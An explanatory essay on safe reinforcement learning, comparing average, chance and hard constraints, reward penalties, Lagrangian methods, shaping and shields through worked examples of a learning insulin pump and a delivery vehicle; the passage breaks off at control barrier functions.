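# Safety-critical reinforcement learning: which domains need constraints to hold during training

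## What it means to keep a constraint while learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used it for games, robots, data-centre cooling and medical treatment. Outside a game, an error can injure a person or wreck a machine. Research on this problem is called safe reinforcement learning, and much of it relies on constraints, which are limits on states or actions that the designer specifies separately from the reward.

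A constraint can apply to the finished controller or to every action the system tries during training. Constraints are harder to satisfy during training because the system has to satisfy them before it has learned which actions violate them. Only some applications need this, and identifying them requires a clear definition of what it means to keep a constraint.

### A pump that learns its doses

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to get it from outside the body. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which harms the eyes and kidneys over years, while too much can lower glucose within hours to a level that causes confusion, seizures and occasionally death. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor under the skin, computes a dose and infuses it. Suppose a reinforcement learning program chooses that dose every five minutes.

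The state is everything about the patient that affects what happens next. For insulin dosing, *Privacy-Preserving Glycemic Management in Type 1 Diabetes* lists the glucose level, past insulin, carbohydrate intake and physiological parameters. The pump receives only part of this information, through a noisy sensor whose readings lag blood glucose by 5 to 18 minutes, according to *Duration of Nocturnal Hypoglycemia Before Seizures* (Buckingham, Wilson and colleagues, 2008). The action is the dose. The reward could be one point for every reading between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the usual target range. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the pump uses to pick a dose from its observations. The return is the sum of the rewards over a period such as a day.

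Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. Suppose the current policy gives 4 units of insulin for a certain dinner and glucose peaks at 220 mg/dL. Five units might work better, but the program has no data on that dose until the pump delivers it. If glucose then settles at 150, the policy shifts towards the larger dose. If glucose drops to 50 at two in the morning, the program learns from that too, but the patient has suffered hypoglycemia.

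### Three ways of stating the limit

The standard model for limits of this kind is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a second running total, the cost, and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays at or below a threshold $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

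Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can give later steps less weight. For the pump, an episode is one day, $\gamma$ is 1, and each reading below 54 mg/dL adds a cost of five minutes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the model is popular partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so much of the mathematics for maximising the return can also be used to limit the cost.

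A chance constraint limits how often anything goes wrong at all. The probability that the system enters an unsafe state at any step of the episode must not exceed some small number $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some}\ t\le T\big)\le\delta$$

A hard constraint must hold at every step, with no averaging over time and no allowance for bad luck. With $\xi$ as the highest cost that any single step may incur, it reads:

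$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi\big)=1\quad\text{for every}\ t$$

Doctors themselves use a limit that applies to an average. In *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (2019), an international panel (Battelino, Danne and colleagues) advised most adults with diabetes to keep fewer than 1% of their readings below 54 mg/dL, or under 15 minutes a day, and recommended using 14 days of data. One per cent of 14 days is about 3 hours 20 minutes, and a patient could spend nearly all of that time below 54 mg/dL in a single night and still meet the target.

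Buckingham and colleagues collected four cases of young people who had a seizure at night while wearing a glucose sensor. In each case, the sensor had read below 60 mg/dL for between 2.25 and 4 hours before the seizure, so a three-hour low falls within the range where seizures have happened. The cases came from an informal request to other doctors, and all four involved a seizure, so they don't show how many people come through a three-hour low unharmed.

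A "low" is any time spent with glucose below 54 mg/dL. The table below compares three invented policies against an average limit of 14 minutes of lows a day, a chance constraint that allows a low on 1% of days, and a hard constraint that allows none.

| What the policy causes | Average limit: 14 min a day | Chance constraint: 1% of days | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-minute low every night | 10 min, kept | 100%, broken | broken |
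| A 3-hour low one night in 14 | 12.9 min, kept | 7.1%, broken | broken |
| A 3-hour low one night in 200 | 0.9 min, kept | 0.5%, kept | broken |

All three meet the average limit, which barely distinguishes a ten-minute dip every night from a three-hour low once every 14 nights. An expectation also averages over people. If one patient in 14 had a three-hour low every night and the others had none, the average would again be 12.9 minutes.

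The chance constraint catches the fortnightly low, but it counts a ten-minute dip the same as a three-hour one, and its meaning depends on the length of the episode. If a three-hour low happens on one night in 200, and nights are independent, a patient has about an 84% chance of at least one within a year. Designers can fix some of this by changing what the constraint measures, for instance by counting only lows that last longer than half an hour, but averaging will still make rare disasters look small.

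One form of constraint can replace another, but the substitute may be stricter or more lenient than the original. The probability of at least one low reading in a day cannot exceed the expected number of low readings, and Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a chance constraint with an average. To allow a low on at most 1% of days, a designer could require an expected 0.01 low readings a day. The one-in-200 policy has 36 low readings on its bad night, or 0.18 a day on average, which is 18 times the substitute limit even though the policy meets the chance constraint itself. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, noting that a suitable cost limit can imply the probabilistic one but that the two are not equivalent. Averaging the chance constraint over time steps is too lenient, because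 the averaged condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient, as *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes. The fortnightly-low policy keeps glucose out of the danger zone 99.1% of the time, yet 7% of days contain a low.

Whether a hard constraint can be enforced depends on what it limits. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explicit constraints, which a program can check from a formula, from implicit ones, which have no exact formula. A cap on insulin per hour is explicit because the pump can compare each dose with the cap before infusing it, so the cap always holds. A requirement that glucose stay above 54 mg/dL is implicit because glucose depends on meals, exercise and how fast the patient absorbs insulin. The pump can only predict glucose, so it may break the limit when the prediction is wrong.

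### Safe training and safe deployment

The three formulas describe which policies are acceptable, but they don't refer to learning, during which a system runs through a long series of policies before it reaches an acceptable one. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) acknowledges that the CMDP describes the set of safe policies without supplying a way to stay inside that set while exploring. The paper recommends reporting the cost of the final policy separately from the average cost over the whole of training.

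The two figures can differ a good deal. Suppose the pump learns over 60 nights, with 45 minutes of lows a night for the first 20 nights, 20 minutes for the next 20, and 5 minutes for the last 20. The final policy, at 5 minutes, is well within the 14-minute limit, but the patient averaged 23 minutes a night over the whole period. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction for a self-driving car, which should not crash during training and also has to respect safety constraints in service.

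A policy can count as "safe throughout training" and still take unsafe actions. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the starting policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy keeps its average or chance constraint, up to an error that depends on the quality of the estimates. Because the guarantee covers policies, single actions can still go wrong at the rate the constraint allows. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With the pump's numbers, estimating the probability of a bad night to within one percentage point, with a failure chance of one in a thousand per update, would require about 166,000 nights of data before each change to the policy under one of the theorem's conditions. That is about 450 years for one patient. A simulator can produce that much data, and Mestres and colleagues trained in simulation before moving the finished policies to a humanoid robot and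 a small drone.

Unlike these constraints, a penalty is a negative reward given for a violation, so the system learns from violations it has already committed. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* describes a dosing program that loses points when glucose leaves the target range, and loses more for extreme lows and highs. Its designers trained it in a simulation, where low glucose harms no one. If it were trained on a patient, the patient would have episodes of low glucose before the program learned to avoid them. Ray and colleagues object that even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not keep training safe. In safe exploration, the actions tried during training also stay within the constraints. One common method is a safety filter, or shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to a violation.

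### Three places to learn

A learning pump can get its experience from a simulator, from recorded data or from a patient.

In a simulator, the program doses virtual patients, which are sets of equations for how glucose responds to food and insulin, so it can give fatal doses during training without harming anyone. The developers then run the policy on real people, a step called sim-to-real transfer. The risk comes from whatever the equations leave out.

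Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded data without trying new actions. The records might be years of sensor readings and doses from ordinary pump users. *Guardian* (2025) cites a project that used this method for ventilators in intensive care. The program doesn't experiment on patients, but it learns little about doses that are missing from the records. If every patient in the records received between 3 and 6 units for dinner, the data contain no evidence about what 9 units would do, so a policy's recommendation of 9 would be a guess.

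Online learning means updating the policy from its own actions on the real system, which here is a person's body. This is attractive for insulin dosing because people differ, and the same person changes with illness, age and season. Ray and colleagues expected a general shift toward online learning because they thought many problems, especially those involving people, would be too hard to simulate well.

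Developers can combine these, for example by training in a simulator, correcting the result against recorded data and then letting the pump adapt to its wearer. Whether a patient is exposed to exploration depends on the last step. A frozen policy, which no longer changes once it is in service, does not vary the dose to see what happens. It can still cause low blood sugar, and its first nights on real patients are a trial of something untested.

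### Four questions for judging a domain

The following questions serve here as a working test. They have no official standing.

1. Does the system carry out exploratory actions on the real equipment or on real people?
2. Is a violation irreversible, or do people bear it who never agreed to the risk?
3. Is there a simulator or a data set good enough to learn from?
4. Can a backup controller (a trusted controller or person that takes over near a limit) step in fast enough?

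Whether patients are exposed to exploration depends on how the maker designs the insulin pump, so the answer varies within the sector. No patients are exposed if the policy is trained on virtual patients and then frozen, but a pump that keeps adjusting its policy while in use exposes its wearer every day.

Some of the harm is irreversible. Buckingham and colleagues mention the fear that severe low blood sugar leaves lasting neurological damage in young children. An adult who chooses an experimental pump has agreed to the risk, and parents agree on a child's behalf, but a driver whose glucose drops at the wheel also endangers people who were never asked. The question here concerns constraint violations rather than irreversibility. Ray and colleagues reject one general definition of safety, that a system can always return to any state it has left, because it forbids good irreversible actions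 along with bad ones. A pump cannot take a dose of insulin back out of the body, so a strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid treatment.

Developers already use simulated patients. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, describes a reinforcement learning method tested on virtual patients who ate without entering their meals into the pump. The simulation is good enough only if a policy that keeps the limit on virtual patients also keeps it on real ones, and only trials in people can establish that. In 2025 Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, still listed safety among the obstacles to clinical use. With some qualification, then, insulin pumps need constraints to hold during training.

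Rescue depends on someone being awake to respond. In one of the four seizure cases, the alarm sounded for 2 hours 15 minutes without waking the 17-year-old who wore it, and her parents could not hear it until they lifted the bedcover. Buckingham and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers lowered the glucose of sleeping volunteers. Ten of 16 healthy people woke up, compared with one of 16 people with type 1 diabetes. The alarm dates from 2008, and a louder one might work better. In an earlier study, children with low glucose woke to repeated alarms in all 11 episodes. Even people who are awake may not notice that their glucose is low. In a small group of people with impaired awareness of lows, 27 of 35 episodes came without symptoms, according to *Electrocardiograpic responses during spontaneous hypoglycaemia in people with type 1 diabetes*.

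An automatic backup is more likely to work at night. Unlike a person, it does not have to be woken, and if two hours or more usually pass before a seizure, a controller that stops insulin at the first sign of falling glucose has time to help, even with an 18-minute sensor lag. It cannot remove insulin already in the body, so it has to act early, and it has far less time when glucose drops quickly while someone is driving on a motorway.

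For the frozen pump, these answers mean the limit applies to the finished policy. The developers may let virtual patients suffer any number of lows, as long as they test the result thoroughly before and after it reaches people. The pump that learns on its wearer needs a hard cap on insulin and an automatic cut-off for the glucose limit from the first dose. Software can enforce the insulin cap exactly, but it can only predict whether glucose will cross its limit. A limit on the 14-day average would not be enough, since one exploratory dinner dose could use up the whole allowance in a night.

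## What a penalty in the reward can guarantee

A penalty is the easiest safety limit to add to a reinforcement learning system, because it changes only the reward, not the learning algorithm. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes this as common practice, including on real machines, and notes that engineers usually choose the size of the penalty by rule of thumb. A simple example shows why the size matters and how many violations may occur before the penalty has any effect.

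### Two routes

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take two routes. The fast route earns 10 points a trip, but on average one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash. The slow route earns 8 points and has no crashes, and the learner knows this from the start. With a penalty $P$ for each crash, the fast route has an expected return of $10 - P/1000$. The slow route is better only when $P$ exceeds 2,000, which is the 2 points lost by driving slowly divided by the crash probability of 0.001. With a penalty of 1,000, the fast route is still worth 9 points, so even an algorithm that works perfectly will learn to take it and keep crashing.

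A penalty of 3,000 makes the slow route better by 1 point on average, but the vehicle has to learn this from noisy returns. On the fast route, 999 trips in 1,000 earn 10 points and the other loses 2,990, so the return has a standard deviation of about 95. The standard error of the average after $n$ trips is $95/\sqrt{n}$. The vehicle needs about 36,000 trips, including about 36 crashes, for the 1-point gap to equal two standard errors.

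| Penalty | Expected return, fast route | Standard deviation | Trips needed | Crashes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 7 | 95 | 36,000 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 316 | 6,200 | 6 |
| 100,000 | −90 | 3,160 | 4,200 | 4 |

A larger penalty helps only up to a point. The gap and the noise eventually grow at the same rate, so the number of trips levels off near 4,000, although this figure is rough because two standard errors is a crude test with so few crashes. No penalty, however large, prevents the first crash, because until then every trip on the fast route has earned 10 points, and a learner without a model or past data has no other information.

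Ray and colleagues objected to the whole approach because the right penalty is hard to choose. No rule derives it from a safety requirement in a way that a developer can check before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may stop the system from learning anything. In the example, the figure of 2,000 comes from the crash rate, which the developer of a real vehicle would not know in advance. Their other objection concerned violations during training. In the table, a penalty of 3,000 leads to the right policy only after 36 crashes.

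Recent results support the objection about calibration. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of eight fixed penalty weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, on five simulated tasks. The average return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level up to a weight of 1 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two. The researchers had to run the whole sweep to find these limits.

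### Accidents too rare to learn from

A car that crashed once in 1,000 trips would be too dangerous for public roads. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) examined how penalties for accidents work when accidents are as rare as they need to be.

Their example is a car learning to overtake. A trip without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly the car completes the manoeuvre, and a trip with an accident scores $-r$. If accidents have probability $p$, they lower the expected return by $pr$. When $pr$ is close to zero, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can outscore a careful one, so $r$ has to be much larger than $1/p$. The variance of the return is then about $pr^2$, which is larger than $r$. For an accident rate of one in a billion and a penalty of 10 billion, the standard deviation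 is about 316,000, while the scores of accident-free trips differ by at most 2.

This noise directly affects learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a policy-gradient method, which makes each trip's actions more or less likely according to the trip's return. Almost all updates would reflect comfort and speed, until the update from a single accident outweighed everything the system had learned from ordinary trips. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the typical return, from each return. The paper argues that this only moves the noise into the estimate of the baseline. The learner would also need a billion trips, on average, to see one accident.

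The billion-trip figure applies when accidents are the learner's only evidence of danger. A reward that also penalises tailgating or near misses provides such evidence on ordinary trips, and a simulator can start trips in dangerous situations. Both measures depend on the designer knowing which situations lead to accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained in a simulator, where crashes hurt no one, so their objection applies even when safety during training is not a concern.

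"Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving" concludes that hard constraints belong outside the learned part of the system. In its design, a learned policy picks the target speed, the position in the lane and which cars to yield to. A conventional planner then finds a path that fits those choices and obeys fixed rules, such as staying on the road and away from the predicted paths of other cars. The paper tests this design on a difficult merge using proprietary software, and describes the test as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

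Other researchers have built safety into the learning algorithm itself. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2025) computes separate policy gradients for efficient driving and for safety, and reports near-zero violations in simulated multi-lane traffic. Checking a rate of one in a billion would take billions of simulated trips, and the result would still depend on whether the simulator included the relevant kinds of accidents.

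### Penalties that adjust themselves

Lagrangian methods replace the fixed penalty with a weight that changes during training. Developers set the limit they want and let the algorithm find the weight, or multiplier, $\lambda$. The system trains on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. After each batch of experience, the algorithm compares the measured cost $\hat{J}_c$ with the limit $d$ and updates the multiplier:

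$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat{J}_c-d)\big\}$$

Here $k$ is the batch number and $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier goes up if the cost was above the limit and down if it was below, though never below zero. The policy then trains against the new multiplier, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the limit in the two-route example is one crash per 10,000 trips, each batch contains 10,000 trips, and each crash above the limit adds 50 to the multiplier. We also assume that crashes occur at exactly their average rate and that the vehicle instantly switches to whichever route is better. The multiplier starts at 0, so the vehicle takes the fast route. It crashes ten times in the first batch, nine more than allowed, which raises the multiplier to 450. After five batches and 50 crashes, the multiplier reaches 2,250 and the vehicle switches to the slow route. With no crashes, the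 multiplier falls by 50 per batch. Six batches later it is 1,950, and the vehicle returns to the fast route. From then on, the vehicle alternates between one fast batch and nine slow ones.

The cycle contains ten crashes in 100,000 trips, which is exactly the limit, and the early crashes are in addition to these. In this example the multiplier is 50 times the running count of crashes above the allowance, so it cannot reach 2,000 until there have been 40 such crashes. A step of 500 per crash would reach 2,000 within one batch, but it would overshoot to 4,500 and react more strongly to bad luck. Starting the multiplier at 5,000 would avoid the early crashes altogether, but the developer would need a rough idea of the crash rate beforehand to choose that figure.

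Real training behaves in much the same way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard update is integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated error. Costs overshoot the limit and oscillate around it, so the system violates the constraint while it trains. Their version damps the oscillation by adding terms for the current excess and its trend.

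This does not solve the problem when the system starts far from the limit. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the accumulated term grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe, and replaces the plain sum with a weighted average. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that push costs up in order to cancel them, though so far only in simulation. All of these controllers respond to costs the system has already incurred, so better tuning can reduce violations during training but gives no guarantee against the first ones.

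A single multiplier also applies the same weight everywhere, even though danger varies from state to state. Some methods therefore learn a separate multiplier for each state. In the driving planner of *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a multiplier of zero marks a safe state, a positive finite one marks the boundary, and an infinite one (in practice, one above a chosen threshold) marks a state from which no policy can keep the constraint. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that training pushes the multiplier towards infinity in such states. For example, if a car is already sliding towards a wall, no penalty at that point will stop it.

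### What the multiplier can and cannot find

Lagrangian methods have strong theoretical support. For any fixed multiplier, the maximum of the reward minus the multiplier times the cost above the limit is an upper bound on what a policy can earn while keeping the limit. The algorithm searches for the multiplier that minimizes this bound. The difference between the lowest bound and the true optimum is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy keeps the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that for any two policies there is a third whose reward and cost are weighted averages of theirs. With neural networks the result holds approximately, and the error shrinks as the network gets better at representing arbitrary policies.

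Under the limit of one crash per 10,000 trips, the best policy in the two-route example takes the fast route with probability 0.1 and earns 8.2 points on average. A multiplier of 2,000 also gives an upper bound of 8.2, so there is no gap between the bound and the best policy's average.

Even so, the multiplier does not identify that policy. The best choice is always the fast route when the multiplier is below 2,000 and always the slow route when it is above. At exactly 2,000, both routes and every mixture of them score the same, including the one that crashes ten times as often as the limit allows. Massiani and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks where some risk is acceptable.

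Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a patrol task. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a point between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each point solves the problem, but no fixed set of weights on the three rewards ensures that the robot learns this. They therefore give the policy the multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier after training ends. They prove that the robot then meets its requirements in the long-run average, with probability one, and earns nearly the best possible reward.

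That guarantee applies to the whole alternating sequence, but not to a single policy taken from it. A developer who froze the delivery vehicle's policy at a random point in the cycle would have a one-in-ten chance of keeping the version that always takes the fast route. The guarantee also allows any number of early violations, as long as the average eventually satisfies the constraint.

Another approach, used in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), adds the accumulated cost to the state and applies a penalty when that cost breaks the constraint. The policy can then behave differently when it is close to the limit, which a single weight on the average cost doesn't permit.

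The zero-gap theorem also assumes that the dynamics are fixed. A gap can appear if the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and wants the constraint to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) demonstrates this with a small example, in which the gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Such gaps matter for sim-to-real transfer, where uncertainty about the dynamics is the main worry.

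### Setting the limit to zero

Many of these difficulties come from allowing a little risk. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that safety-critical problems should allow none. They accept positive limits for costs such as battery use or wear, where some is tolerable. But they argue that when any cost means a catastrophic failure, no amount is acceptable, and a positive limit is another setting to tune and doesn't express what the designer wants. Their experiments partly support this. Raising the limit from 0 to 15 for existing methods reduced safety on the easier tasks without much gain in reward, while on harder tasks the reward rose modestly.

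Another reason to set the limit at zero is that it turns the average constraint of a CMDP into a hard constraint. Costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if the probability of any cost is zero. With any higher limit, long safe stretches can offset a rare disaster in the average.

A cost limit of zero is awkward for Lagrangian methods, because the measured cost can never fall below the limit and so the multiplier can only rise. With this limit, the delivery vehicle would stop crashing for good soon after its 40th crash. Wagner and colleagues warn that in a noisier problem, a multiplier that starts too low permits unsafe behaviour, and one that is too high leaves the system permanently overcautious. Their method has no multiplier. Instead, each update must achieve a fixed share (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available from a small change of policy,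 and can use the remaining freedom to improve the reward. In problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to zero cost and the highest reward possible at that cost.

None of this makes training safe. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation or a controlled setting, and they do not address safe exploration. They also recommend extra safeguards in deployment, because no method they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

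Paternain and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover a limit of zero, because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and no policy can have a negative cost. The lack of such a policy also matters when learning from data. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) constructs a problem with no such policy, in which a learner cannot ensure zero violation.

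### When a finite penalty is large enough

Massiani and colleagues prove a result for exactly this case. They start from the observation that a system can be doomed before it fails. A robot that has driven off a shelf has not broken yet, but it will when it hits the floor. The states from which the system can still avoid failure forever make up what they call the viability kernel. If failure always follows within a time $T_f$ of leaving the kernel, there is a finite threshold for the penalty:

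$$p^{*}=\big(R_U\,\tau-V_{\min}\big)\,e^{T_f/\tau}-R_U\,\tau$$

$R_U$ is the highest reward per unit of time among doomed states, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value that the best safe policy has from any state in the kernel, and $\tau$ is the time horizon over which the system weighs future rewards. With any penalty above $p^*$, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can and is the best policy for the task among those that do. A penalty far above $p^*$ is no worse in theory, but Massiani and colleagues caution that a very large one can cause numerical problems and poor exploration.

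The exponential term can make the threshold very large. In the shelf example, a badly designed reward gives the robot −1 per unit of time on the shelf and +1 while falling. If the fall lasts one unit of time and $\tau$ is also one, a penalty of about 4.4 is enough to keep the robot on the shelf. If the fall lasts five units, the penalty has to be about 295. Delayed harm from an insulin pump would have the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 for every five minutes, if low blood sugar occurs three hours after the dose, the penalty has to be 44 times larger to offset the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has to be only 1.4 times larger.

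The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simple satellite that could crash or drift out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the target orbit, any penalty above zero gave a safe result. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because the satellite could collect rewards on its way to failure.

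These proofs assume deterministic dynamics. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers chance outcomes by assuming that every unsafe policy has at least probability $\eta$ of a violation. A sufficient penalty is then the largest total cost a safe policy could incur, divided by $\eta$. The threshold of 2,000 in the two-route example has the same form. If the fast route crashed once in a million trips, the threshold would be 2 million. Without a minimum probability of violation, there may be no single penalty that works for every case.

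Massiani and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for policies represented by neural networks, which most developers use. They also expect penalties to harm performance where no policy can rule out failure. Both results cover only the policy at the end of a successful optimisation, so they don't limit how many failures happen before then.

### Potential-based shaping

Developers often add rewards to speed up learning, and one kind has a guarantee that can sound like a safety property. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based shaping in 1999. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and each move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps the extras cancel, leaving only the ends:

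$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the shaping adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

This is a drawback for safety. Suppose the crash penalty is only 1,000, so that the fast route is worth 9 points and the other route 8, and the designer tries to discourage the fast route by giving its road a potential of −500. Without discounting, the vehicle loses 500 points on entering the road and gets them back on leaving it, whether it arrives or crashes, so the fast route is still worth 9 points. Early in training, the vehicle may avoid the road until it learns about the refund. If the designer withholds the refund after a crash, the shaping becomes an ordinary crash penalty of 500. Potential-based shaping is useful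 for reaching a safe policy sooner when the penalty already makes that policy optimal.

Potentials can help enforce a limit if the reward depends on the final total counted against it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies them to a running total for the constraint, kept as part of the state. The intermediate terms cancel as before, but the remaining term depends on how far the total exceeds the limit. The reward stays bounded, whereas an earlier method imposes an infinite penalty once the total passes the limit.

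### Conditions under which a penalty suffices

A penalty is enough if violations during training harm no one, or do damage the developer is willing to pay for. That usually means training in a simulator, where 36 crashes waste only a little computing time. The simulator also has to produce violations often enough for the system to learn from them, or supply warning signs such as near misses.

The guarantee also depends on the task. Some policy must be able to avoid violations entirely, and harm must follow its cause soon enough that the penalty still matters after discounting. The developer must also be able to train repeatedly with different penalties and then test the frozen policy separately, because the theorems do not cover the neural network that training produces.

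The insulin pump can meet these conditions if it learns from virtual patients, but not if it learns on its wearer. For systems that learn in use, *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) notes that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both guarantee safety in every episode and approach the best possible performance, even in very simple problems. The paper assumes that the learner starts with a policy known to be safe by some margin, such as doing nothing. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) also starts from a baseline policy that stays below the safety limit by a set margin. In the two-route example, that policy is the slow route.

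## How safe exploration methods prevent violations, and what they must know first

Safe exploration methods try to prevent even the first crash, which penalties cannot do, by giving the learner some information about the system beforehand. Some methods need the full equations of motion, while others need only one cautious policy. If the information is wrong, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

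### Why a learner needs some knowledge in advance

Suppose a machine has two unlabelled buttons, A and B. One does useful work and the other destroys the machine. The learner has no manual, model or data, and presses A first with probability $p$. The first press destroys the machine with probability $p$ if A is the fatal button, and $1-p$ if B is. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so no rule for choosing the first button has a failure rate below 50% in both cases. More computing power would not help, because the learner has the same information in both cases until it presses a button.

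Surviving a press doesn't help much either, because a learner that doesn't know how many buttons are fatal can't infer anything about button B from a harmless press of A. On a machine with 100 buttons, one of them fatal, a learner that tries 20 at random has a 20% chance of destroying the machine, and one that tries all 100 to compare them is certain to destroy it. The learner could press nothing, but only if the designer knows that doing nothing is safe, as it is for a parked robot but not for a drone in the air.

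*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls safety during exploration "ill-posed" without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the system behaves. This prior knowledge can be a model of the system, a limit on how abruptly its behaviour changes, or a policy that already satisfies the constraint. Many methods combine these.

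### Shields

A shield uses a model of the system to reject any action that would cause a violation or make one unavoidable. Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall, is moving towards it at 2.5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. The robot would not hit the wall in that time, but it would end up 1.74 m away, moving at 2.7 m/s and needing 1.82 m to stop, so the shield rejects the action. If the robot holds its speed instead, it will have 1.75 m left and need 1.56 m to stop, so the shield allows that.

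The viability kernel from the previous section is the set of states from which the robot can still avoid the wall. Every allowed action keeps the robot in the kernel, and every state in the kernel has at least one allowed action. So if the model is correct, a robot that starts inside the kernel always has a safe action available, whatever action its policy selects.

The same reasoning applies to the insulin pump. Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the patient has a reading of 130 and one unit still active, glucose should settle near 90. Another unit would take it to 50, below the limit of 54, so a shield would reject that unit even though the current reading is far above the limit.

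A short formula describes the kernel for one robot and one wall, but a computer has to calculate it for a more complicated system. If the computer uses a grid with 100 values for each of six state variables, the grid has a trillion cells.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 3.1 m to stop from 2.5 m/s, so a shield that assumes stronger braking will approve speeds that end in a crash. The shield also can't account for obstacles that the sensors miss. At 2.5 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds before braking adds half a metre to the stopping distance, and the robot in the example has only 19 cm to spare. If a person steps out 1 m ahead, the robot has no safe action. To prevent this, the designer has to assume where people might appear and keep the robot slow enough to stop for them.

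### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a number $h(s)$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the robot, it can be the distance to the wall. A safety filter then limits how fast this number may fall in one step:

$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

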